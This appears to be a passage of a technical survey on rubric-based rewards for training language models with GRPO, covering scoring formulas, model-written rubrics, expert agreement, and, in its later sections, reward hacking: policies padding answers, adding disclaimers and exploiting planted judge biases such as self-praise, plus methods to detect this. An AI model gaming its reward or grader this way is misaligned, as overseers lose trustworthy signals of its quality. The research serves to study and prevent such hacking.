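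### Adding up the verdicts

Suppose a developer writes this rubric for the question about the one-dollar coat.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says that the shop probably has to sell, because the advertisement is definite enough to be an offer | +5 |
| States the usual rule that an advertisement only invites customers to make an offer | +3 |
| Warns that the customer's damages depend on proof of the coat's value | +2 |
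| Cites a case that does not exist | −4 |

Let $w_j$ be the weight of criterion *j*, and let $c_j$ be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. The total is

$$T = \sum_j w_j c_j$$

Here it can run from −4 to 10. Other questions have other ranges, so developers rescale the total, and they use two formulas to do it. If *P* is the sum of the positive weights (10 here) and *N* is the combined size of the negative ones (4 here), the formulas are

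$$R_{\text{pos}} = \frac{T}{P} \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_{\text{all}} = \frac{T + N}{P + N}$$

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025), a test of legal and financial advice, uses $R_{\text{pos}}$ for its main scores. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) uses a formula that amounts to $R_{\text{all}}$. It rewords each fault as a virtue, such as "The response avoids misinformation", and gives credit for every virtue an answer has. The table applies both formulas to four answers to the coat question.

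| Answer | Total | $R_{\text{pos}}$ | $R_{\text{all}}$ | Advantage under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right conclusion, usual rule and warning | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.58 |
| Right conclusion and usual rule, with an invented case | 4 | 0.40 | 0.57 | −0.07 |
| "No, because an advertisement is only an invitation to customers" | 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.34 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | −1.17 |

$R_{\text{all}}$ gives the empty answer 4/14, or 0.29, for not inventing a case, which looks like a reward for silence. Under GRPO it has no effect. Replacing *T* with $P R_{\text{pos}}$ gives

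$$R_{\text{all}} = \frac{P}{P+N}\,R_{\text{pos}} + \frac{N}{P+N} = 0.71\,R_{\text{pos}} + 0.29$$

*P* and *N* are the same for every answer to a question, so the two rewards differ only by a shift and a scale. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the shift, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale, so both rewards give the same advantages.

The choice of formula does matter if a developer changes either step. Some researchers leave out the division because it distorts honest confidence scores. Without it, $R_{\text{all}}$ shrinks every difference between answers by the factor P/(P+N), so questions with heavy penalties affect the policy less. Clipping also breaks the equivalence. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for grading with rubrics, uses $R_{\text{pos}}$ but raises any negative score to 0. An answer that gets nothing right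 and cites an invented case then scores 0 instead of −0.4, the same as an empty answer, so the policy is not penalised for inventing a case when the rest of its answer earns no credit.

Both formulas also let an answer's strengths offset its faults. The answer with the invented case outranks the honest but half-right one by 4 to 3, though a lawyer who had to rely on one of them might well prefer the honest one. Changing the penalty from −4 to −6 would reverse the order, but the developer has to foresee the problem, and the right penalty depends on what else the rubric contains. Akyürek and colleagues reserve weights of 8 to 10 for criteria that a response must meet to address the question. But in a weighted sum, an answer can miss one of these and recover the points elsewhere.

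### Rubrics written from reference answers

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used language models to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. GPT-4o (for medicine) or o3-mini (for science) used each question and its reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, so most are close to the minimum length.

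One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer gives 780 milliequivalents as the full correction but recommends only about 150, because rapid correction is dangerous. The rubric gives 5 points for the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150, and 4 for explaining why a partial correction is safer. A policy that answers 780 would earn nothing from a verifier that checks only the final answer, but this rubric gives it credit for the calculation. Any mistake in the reference answer also carries over into the rubric.

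Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning the rubric into a reward. In the explicit version, the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, and a program adds them up with fixed weights: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10. With 16 sampled answers and 7.5 criteria, the explicit version needs about 120 verdicts per question, while the implicit version needs 16 scores.

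They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, they trained other policies with three different rewards: a 1-to-10 score given without a rubric, a 1-to-10 score based on comparing the answer with the reference, and a score based on the same four general criteria for every question. They tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond.

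The implicit version did best overall. It beat the score without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms. General criteria, such as "The response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question because they miss what a particular question requires.

It is a little surprising that one overall score beat separate verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch make separate verdicts the default in their toolkit, because a judge that grades everything at once may let one strong point influence how it grades the rest. The result is compatible with their concern if separate verdicts are individually more accurate but the fixed weights combine them badly. Gunjal and colleagues do describe fixed weights as brittle. A drawback of the overall score is that a developer can no longer see which criteria produced it.

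### What the reference answer contributes

Gunjal and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. They trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Reward | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Score from 1 to 10, guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

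The judge sees the reference answer while grading in the top row, and the model writing the rubric sees it in the bottom row. Either a rubric or a reference answer adds about 8 points, and the two together add 12. Writing rubrics without references lowers the score by 3.9 points and removes nearly all of the rubric's advantage over showing the judge a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpasses that baseline, but the difference is 0.3 points.

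The loss makes sense, because a model needs the correct answer to write a useful criterion. If it treats advertisements as never being offers, its most important criterion for the coat question will reward the wrong conclusion. The loss is smaller when a stronger model writes the rubric. Without references, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, compared with 31.9% for those of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Rubrics written by doctors led to 34.8%, slightly less than the 35.9% from model-written rubrics with references. A developer with good reference answers may therefore not need experts to write the criteria.

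These figures should be read with some caution, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and marked the test, as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did for some of Su and colleagues' policies. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its questions are multiple choice, but the gain there is much smaller.

It is less clear which parts of the rubric matter. In another comparison on HealthBench, the full rubrics gave a score of 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, while removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, so having several criteria seems to matter more than weighting them carefully.

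Removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model has difficulty predicting the mistakes a policy will make. The wording of the pitfalls may also have contributed. Their instructions for medical rubrics tell the writer to begin pitfalls with phrases such as "Does not mention", and the bicarbonate rubric has one for answers that do not mention the risks of rapid correction. That pitfall describes a fault, but the explicit formula adds 0.9 for it, as if it described a merit. If the judge received the wording unchanged, an answer could earn credit for leaving out the warning.

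The benefit of rubrics also varied widely with the size of the judge. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. With a 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family, it scored 25.0% with rubrics and 24.9% without. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics help small judges most, which fits the results for the 7-billion-parameter judge better than those for the 14-billion-parameter judge.

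### How far experts agree

HealthBench and PRBench are the best sources on rubrics written by experts. Both are tests, but developers can also train on such rubrics, as Gunjal and colleagues did with part of HealthBench. PRBench has 500 legal and 600 financial questions, with 19,356 criteria written by 182 professionals. Each question has 10 to 30 criteria, weighted in whole numbers from −10 to +10. Criteria with negative weights cover faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

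Akyürek and colleagues had other experts review the finished rubrics, and these reviewers accepted 93.9% of the criteria. That is reassuring, but accepting a colleague's criterion is easier than thinking of it independently. We can't infer from the figure whether two lawyers would write the same rubric for the coat question, or whether both would set the penalty for an invented case at −4.

Experts agree less about whether an answer meets a criterion. When pairs of experts graded the same responses to 101 PRBench questions, Cohen's kappa was 0.59. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 doctors, who disagreed on 22.5% of criterion-response pairs. The doctors marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two doctors voting at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of pairs. This gives a kappa of roughly 0.36,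 well below PRBench's.

The difference in criteria probably explains part of the gap. The HealthBench verdicts concern 34 general criteria that recur across many conversations, and a panel of language models classed about 70% of them as requiring a value judgement. PRBench criteria usually name a specific fact or step. The two tests also differ in subject and in the responses the experts graded, so the comparison is only suggestive.

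Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the individual case. Dropping the votes of the seven most unusual doctors lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

When a conversation lacked context or contained an ambiguous phrase, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as in conversations without any uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Developers could reduce disagreement by adding the missing facts to the question before anyone writes a rubric, but the benefit would be modest because this kind of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

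Some disagreement is tolerable, because a rubric averages over many verdicts. Suppose all criteria have equal weight and a judge has an independent 20% chance of getting each verdict wrong. With one criterion, the standard deviation of the error in the score is 0.40. With 17 criteria, the median for PRBench's legal questions, it falls to about 0.10. Errors that the judge repeats across criteria do not average out.

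Model judges now agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. On PRBench, kappa with the experts was 0.60 for o4-mini and 0.54 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Rao and Callison-Burch found more room for improvement in chemistry, using exam answers from 1,240 students that human graders had marked against 27 criteria. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced 78.0% of the graders' verdicts in a held-out sample, and 80.7% when shown five graded examples. Other researchers had trained an older and much smaller model on graded answers, and it reached 86.8%. Training a judge for a particular kind of question may therefore help more than choosing a larger one.

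Rewards are also noisier for criteria that require more judgement. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade reports by AI research assistants on 931 criteria. Their verdicts differed about 14–15% of the time on criteria about listing items or going into depth, and 27.9% of the time on criteria about critical analysis.

A criterion can also be too coarse to give partial credit. Akyürek and colleagues ask for criteria that each test exactly one thing, but one of their examples gives 10 points to a response that states all four steps to take in a financial emergency and none to one that states only three. This is the all-or-nothing grading that rubrics are meant to avoid. Splitting the criterion into four, one for each step, would allow partial credit.

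Rubrics are useful where experts disagree about the conclusion. The first criterion for the coat question rewards "probably has to sell", and a lawyer who reached the opposite conclusion could object. A developer could instead reward an answer for explaining that the outcome depends on whether the advertisement is definite, so that lawyers on either side could earn the points for a well-argued opinion. PRBench has a category for handling uncertainty, which includes setting out how the law applies to different versions of the facts.

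### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A policy in training soon stops writing terrible answers, so the reward has to be accurate about good ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, put this in mathematical form. If *r* is the reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it, the ideal policy after training is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

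where *x* is the question and *y* the answer. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the probability of an answer with a reward of 0.9 by $e^2$, or about 7.4, relative to one with a reward of 0.5. High-scoring answers come to dominate what the policy writes, so mistakes in ranking them do the most damage. In Zhang and colleagues' calculations, a reward that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly gets close to the best possible result once the policy has moved a moderate distance from its starting point. The calculations assume that answers of equal quality always get equal rewards, which no real judge can guarantee.

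A rubric can easily fail to separate the best answers, because any two that meet every criterion tie. Zhang and colleagues break the ties by improving the rubric before training. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the question alone. It then compares two strong answers from other models, identifies what makes one better, and adds or changes criteria to capture the difference. Further rounds use the two answers that score highest under the current rubric. In one medical example, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one answer met it. For the coat question, the new criterion might be whether the answer explains that "first come, first served" limits who can accept.

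They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 5,000 health questions and, separately, on 1,147 finance questions. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to those of the developer's finished version, along with scores on the expert rubrics of HealthBench and PRBench.

| Training | Health, wins | HealthBench | Finance, wins | PRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
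| Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro, no rubric | 25.8% | 0.300 | 26.0% | 0.222 |
| Rubric from the question alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
| Refined on one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
| Refined on four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 0.296 |
| The same, with answers from several models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

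Comparing great answers helped more than comparing good ones, and more comparisons helped further. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, so the win rates largely measure how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences. Zhang and colleagues chose this arrangement to keep differences in taste out of the experiment. The expert rubrics are better evidence of real improvement, and they show the same order with smaller gains.

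On health questions, training with the unrefined rubric did no better than imitating Gemini's answers. A developer who has excellent answers from a stronger model can train on them directly, and a rubric written without using those answers may add nothing.

Zhang and colleagues also checked how often each type of rubric ranked two strong answers in the same order as GPT-4.1. With ties counted as errors, the unrefined rubrics did so 40.3% of the time and the best refined ones 49.2%. The rubrics refined on answers from several models reached only 47.9% but produced the better policy, so this measure of accuracy does not explain the whole gain. Refinement only delayed the point at which longer training began to make the policy worse.

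### Rubrics that change during training

A rubric that separates answers well at the start of training may stop doing so as the policy improves. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured this in a model that alternates between acting as the policy and writing the rubrics, on a fixed schedule. A group whose answers all receive the same reward gives GRPO no learning signal. Such groups made up between 27% and 32% of the total up to step 800, and 44% at step 1,000.

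Chen and colleagues separate two reasons that a group of answers can receive near-identical rewards. Either the answers are almost the same, in which case a new rubric would not help, or they differ in ways that the rubric misses. Their method, RACE, skips both kinds of group when it updates the policy and saves only the second kind to train the rubric writer. It also switches between training the policy and training the rubric writer when rewards stop varying, instead of on a fixed schedule. The resulting policy averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for the fixed schedule and 71.0 for the unchanging rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. Most of these benchmarks have checkable answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming, so the results are limited evidence about the long answers for which developers want rubrics.

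RACE can also train its rubric writer to favour an answer that may be no better than the alternative. When the scores in a group barely differ, RACE saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and rewards new rubrics that widen the gap in the same direction. If the scores are exactly equal, a fixed rule decides which answer counts as better.

Another approach changes the difficulty of the criteria. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents CoCA, which samples some answers normally and others with the rubric in the prompt. If every answer in both groups meets a criterion, a language model makes it stricter, and if none does, the model makes it easier. For the coat question, "definite enough to be an offer" might become "some advertisements can be offers". This gives partial credit within a criterion and restores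 a difference in scores that GRPO can use. The same rule is riskier for penalties. If every answer cites an invented case, CoCA loosens the criterion to punish only clear violations, which weakens the penalty when the fault is most common.

The paper also tests Online Rubrics, an earlier method by Rezaei and colleagues that creates new criteria during training by comparing pairs of responses. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks in medicine, science and psychology.

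| Policy | Untrained | Fixed rubrics | Online Rubrics | CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.40 | 59.36 | 59.50 | 61.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.54 | 63.98 | 65.37 | 66.41 |

Fixed rubrics in the style of Gunjal and colleagues account for about 85% of CoCA's total gain with either policy. The remaining roughly 15% combines the effect of revising the rubric with that of training the policy to reproduce, without seeing the rubric, what it can do with the rubric in view. A developer with limited time should probably write good fixed rubrics first.

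### Changing how the verdicts combine

That advice may not hold for every task. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to write and to play fictional characters. Training slightly lowered its role-play score, from 60.9 to 60.0 with fixed rubrics, and to 59.6 and 58.6 with two methods that adapt their criteria.

Li and colleagues argue that better criteria are not enough if the scoring method stays the same. For example, if a judge gives a continuous score for overall quality, an essay with made-up statistics may lose little even after the developer adds a criterion about factual support. A separate deduction for each unsupported figure would lower its score far more. Their system, EvoRS, therefore revises the whole reward every five training steps. A language model identifies weaknesses in recent rewards and proposes changes to the criteria, the scoring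 method or the way scores combine. The system tests each proposal on the same recent answers and keeps the current reward if no proposal is better.

EvoRS raised the role-play score to 65.7. When Li and colleagues let it change only the criteria, the score was 61.2, barely above the untrained policy. Training with the final reward from the start gave 60.6, so the gain depended on changing the reward as the policy changed. The differences were much smaller on writing tasks, where EvoRS scored 57.0, fixed rubrics 56.5 and the untrained policy 54.9. The evidence for revising the scoring method comes mainly from role-play, where quality is especially hard to divide into yes-or-no criteria.

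One of the adaptive methods in that comparison, OpenRS, writes a rubric for each pair of responses based on how they differ, which makes ties less likely. But GRPO needs one reward per answer, so a developer has to convert the comparisons into scores, for example by counting how many each answer wins. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 takes 120 comparisons. The results may also be inconsistent if the criteria change from pair to pair. Among three opinions on the coat, the first could beat the second on legal accuracy, the second could beat the third on practical advice, and the third could beat the first on clarity. Each would have one win, so GRPO would learn nothing from the group. OpenRS had the lowest role-play score of the methods Li and colleagues tested, at 58.6, although in writing it was nearly level with fixed rubrics.

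### Criteria from documents and programs

Developers can also take criteria from existing text. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* derives rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The judge has access to supporting material that the policy does not, so it can check details without relying on its own knowledge. After training with GRPO, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model earned 71.7% of the available reward on new rubrics of the same kind. It also improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks unrelated to the documents, which is better evidence of general learning than the rubric score.

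When part of an answer has a definite solution, a program can check that part and a judge can grade the rest. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone. For the coat question, a program could search a legal database for every case the answer cites. The −4 penalty would then not depend on whether the judge recognises an invented case name.

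However, mixing the two kinds of criteria can lead a model to improve on those that programs can check and get worse on those that need judgement. *Rubric as Reward* reports this result across an experiment on logic puzzles with a 3-billion-parameter model and five criteria. Programs checked the final answer, the validity of each step and the layout, while use of the premises and completeness of the reasoning required judgement. The best reward used the program-checked criteria and raised accuracy by 6.6 points to 51.8%, or about 11 more puzzles out of 166. Policies with almost the same accuracy also differed greatly in the quality of their reasoning, which a developer who looked only at final answers would have missed.

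## How models learn to satisfy a rubric without answering better

A policy can earn a higher rubric score without writing better answers, either because the judge makes mistakes or because the rubric rewards the wrong things (misspecification). Suppose an answer to the one-dollar coat question says only that the customer "may sue for damages". If the judge credits it with warning about proof of the coat's value, that is an error a better judge would avoid. Now suppose another answer meets every criterion but adds four unwanted pages on consumer law. Even a perfect judge would give it full marks, because the rubric has no criterion against padding.

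Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policies' answers but never supplied rewards. They looked for judge errors by comparing the panel's verdict on each criterion with the training judge's, and for faults in the rubrics by having the panel compare answers first using the rubric and then without it.

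On the original model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and it erred mostly by giving credit it should have withheld. In science, it wrongly gave credit in 19.8% of its verdicts and wrongly withheld it in 4.4%.

### The exploitation rate

A rising reward can combine real improvement with judge errors. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues tested each policy every 25 steps on 300 held-out questions and looked only at criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

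$$E = \frac{\sum_j w_j N_j J_j}{\sum_j w_j N_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion *j*, $N_j$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J_j$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Suppose the judge starts to credit three criteria of the coat rubric, worth 5, 3 and 2 points. If the panel unanimously rejects only the 2-point one, the exploitation rate is 2/10, or 20%. The measure is conservative because a credit that divides the panel does not count as wrong.

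| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed almost the same rise under the weak medical judge, so the problem is not limited to small models.

The exploitation rate can also rise without more errors, because it is the share of credited gains that are false. If the judge wrongly credits criteria worth 40 points in every interval while real gains fall from 60 points to 20, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. A similar slowdown in real gains probably explains part of the increase in medicine, where the panel's own score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps and then slipped to 0.36.

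Results on HealthBench were similar. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter). With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed near that level.

### What judges wrongly credit

GPT-5.4 described the error in each of 53,447 cases where credit was wrongly given, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The table illustrates each kind with the coat question.

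| Judge error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly earns the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | States the usual rule and explains why this advertisement is an exception | States only the usual rule |
| Treating something implied as if the answer stated it | 34.6% | Warns that damages depend on proof of the coat's value | "The customer may sue for damages" |
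| Accepting a related idea or a mention of the topic | 29.4% | Says that the advertisement is definite enough to be an offer | Says that the advertisement is misleading |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. Developers could probably prevent many errors of the first kind by splitting compound criteria.

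*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) studied an extreme case in which the judge credits information that is missing altogether. For example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the policy to ask where the patient lives. The policy only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge marks the criterion as met.

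To measure how far credit depends on the required content, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had done so before, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, they still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. Deleting the required content thus lowered these rates by only 11 and 25 points more than deleting generic statements did. If GPT-5.5 left traces of the required content behind, these results overstate the judges' errors.

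Their remedy, MetaRubric, has the judge score each criterion in three ways: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required information or action, and whether evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three scores:

$$\rho = \min(u_{\text{satisfied}},\ u_{\text{contained}},\ u_{\text{supported}})$$

If the stent answer scores 0.9 for satisfying the criterion but 0 on whether it contains a question about the patient's location, it earns nothing. On most tasks, a small model also tries to answer multiple-choice questions using only the policy's reply, which tests whether the reply contains the facts. Between training stages, MetaRubric clarifies ambiguous criteria and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails.

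On PubMedQA, a test about medical research papers, MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points with three policies. Much of this gain did not require a better judge, since the best of the other policies trained with improved algorithms trailed MetaRubric by only 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points. Removing the checks for content and evidence lowered the score on the hard part of HealthBench by 1.2 points, while freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. Fan and Yoon trained each configuration only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

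### Planting a bias in the judge

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell when a policy begins to exploit one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a test environment, CHERRL, that plants a known bias. One judge grades the answer against the rubric, and another checks for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The reward is

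$$r = J + 0.5\,b$$

where *J* is the rubric score and *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. CHERRL records the two parts separately. Hacking begins when both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature pass set thresholds.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, with one of four biases in each run. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs.

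| Feature that earns the bonus | Dataset | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly closing remarks | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words or phrases | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words or phrases | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| A three-part format | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |

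The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers. Policies tended to find a bias sooner when the feature accompanied successful answers, probably because training reinforced both together. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly, and the order in which policies found the biases does not exactly match the order of the odds ratios.

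Training with the self-praise bonus harmed the model even though the policy took 460 steps to start exploiting this bias. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 36.1 after training with the bonus. Policies may take longer to find the smaller biases of real judges, because the bonus is large given that Wang and colleagues count a rubric score above 0.5 as success. However, the relation between the odds ratio and the starting step still held when they reduced the bonus to 0.3.

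### Noticing the problem during training

Because researchers know when hacking starts in CHERRL, they can also use it to test methods of detecting hacking. Wang and colleagues built an auditing agent that reads a training log containing the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut the policy may have learned, and searches the steps in between to find where it first appears.

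Across the six hacked runs, the agent's estimates were off by 20 steps on average, compared with 33 for a general coding agent using the same model. A simpler monitor, which examined each checkpoint on its own, missed the hacking in three runs. An audit cost about five cents. The agent was less reliable at identifying causes. For example, it attributed the friendly closing remarks to padding with commentary, so a developer would need to check its diagnosis before changing the reward. All six runs contained hacking, so the test could not measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

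Mahmoud and colleagues derive a warning signal from the policy's own probabilities, which needs no other model. The policy first writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. A program then computes how likely the policy would be to write the same answers with and without the rubric in view. If *x* is the question, *C* the rubric and *y* an answer of |*y*| tokens, the signal is the average of

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|y|}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

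The average is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, the answers it would write if it could see it. Those answers are a useful target, since before training the panel gave the medical policy 0.75 when the policy could see the rubric and 0.25 when it could not.

In all four main runs, the signal closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, it peaked partway through training while the reward kept rising. In the medical runs with three policy sizes, the checkpoint at that peak was at most 0.13 points below the best checkpoint on the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points below for the checkpoint with the highest training reward. Stopping at the peak therefore gives a small benefit. Because the signal takes answers written to the rubric as ideal, it cannot detect faults in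 the rubric.

### Higher scores for worse answers

The answers got worse in important ways even though the strong medical judge made few errors. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained policy with the original model on 500 questions. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

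| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions for judging without a rubric may have exaggerated the decline. Judges had to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. The scale for factual correctness also depends on the number of false claims, so a longer answer with the same error rate gets a lower mark. As the policy met more criteria that require content, its answers contained more claims and more errors, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. Padding is still a fault, but a reader who wants a thorough answer might mind it less than these judges did. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

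Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics focus too much on what an answer should include and too little on what it should avoid. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than to foresee every way it could go wrong. The researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. By weight, 90.2% of them reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a safety disclaimer or a style feature, and only 8.6% concern errors or unwanted content.

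The policy's behaviour fits this explanation. Over training, the share of inclusion criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are easy to append to any answer, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Average answer length grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

This evidence is only correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on more balanced rubrics. They also ran each setting only once and used a panel of models to judge correctness. On answers that human experts had marked, the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, and the weak judge was only three to seven points behind the panel members. Some of the credits that the strong judge gave and the panel rejected may therefore have been right.

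### The criteria or the weighted sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal in three runs but attributes it to the weighted sum, which lets easy additions make up for missing the key advice. In edits to an untrained model's medical answers, naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

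The experiment then changed one part of the reward at a time. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter policy on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The general criteria, which doctors agreed on, test whether the answer suits the patient's situation. The detailed criteria are specific to each question and resemble those used in training.

| Reward used in training | General criteria | Detailed criteria |
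|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all or nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| All criteria rewritten as a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

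A failure clause cancels the credit for a whole group if an answer has a specified fault, such as delaying urgent care. Combining the verdicts differently recovered roughly a third of the loss on the general criteria, while shorter answers and new weights recovered almost nothing. This helps explain why Gunjal and colleagues got better results from one overall score than from adding separate verdicts.

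The sum cannot be the whole explanation, because the policy scored 17 points below the untrained model even with a single group, when there was nothing to add up. The contents of the rubrics may explain some of the rest, as Mahmoud and colleagues propose. Both studies used medical rubrics from the same collection, RubricHub, so neither shows how common the problem is with other rubrics.

The reversal also depends on the subject and the judge. In writing, two judges that were given no rubric preferred the trained policy in nearly every decided comparison. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of decided comparisons and the other in 90.3%. Evidence that answers have become worse therefore needs to come from more than one judge, and preferably from some human readers.

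### Which remedies address which failure

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Tested in training |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | Judge errors | Yes |
| Separate checks for content and evidence | Judge errors | Yes, with a modest effect |
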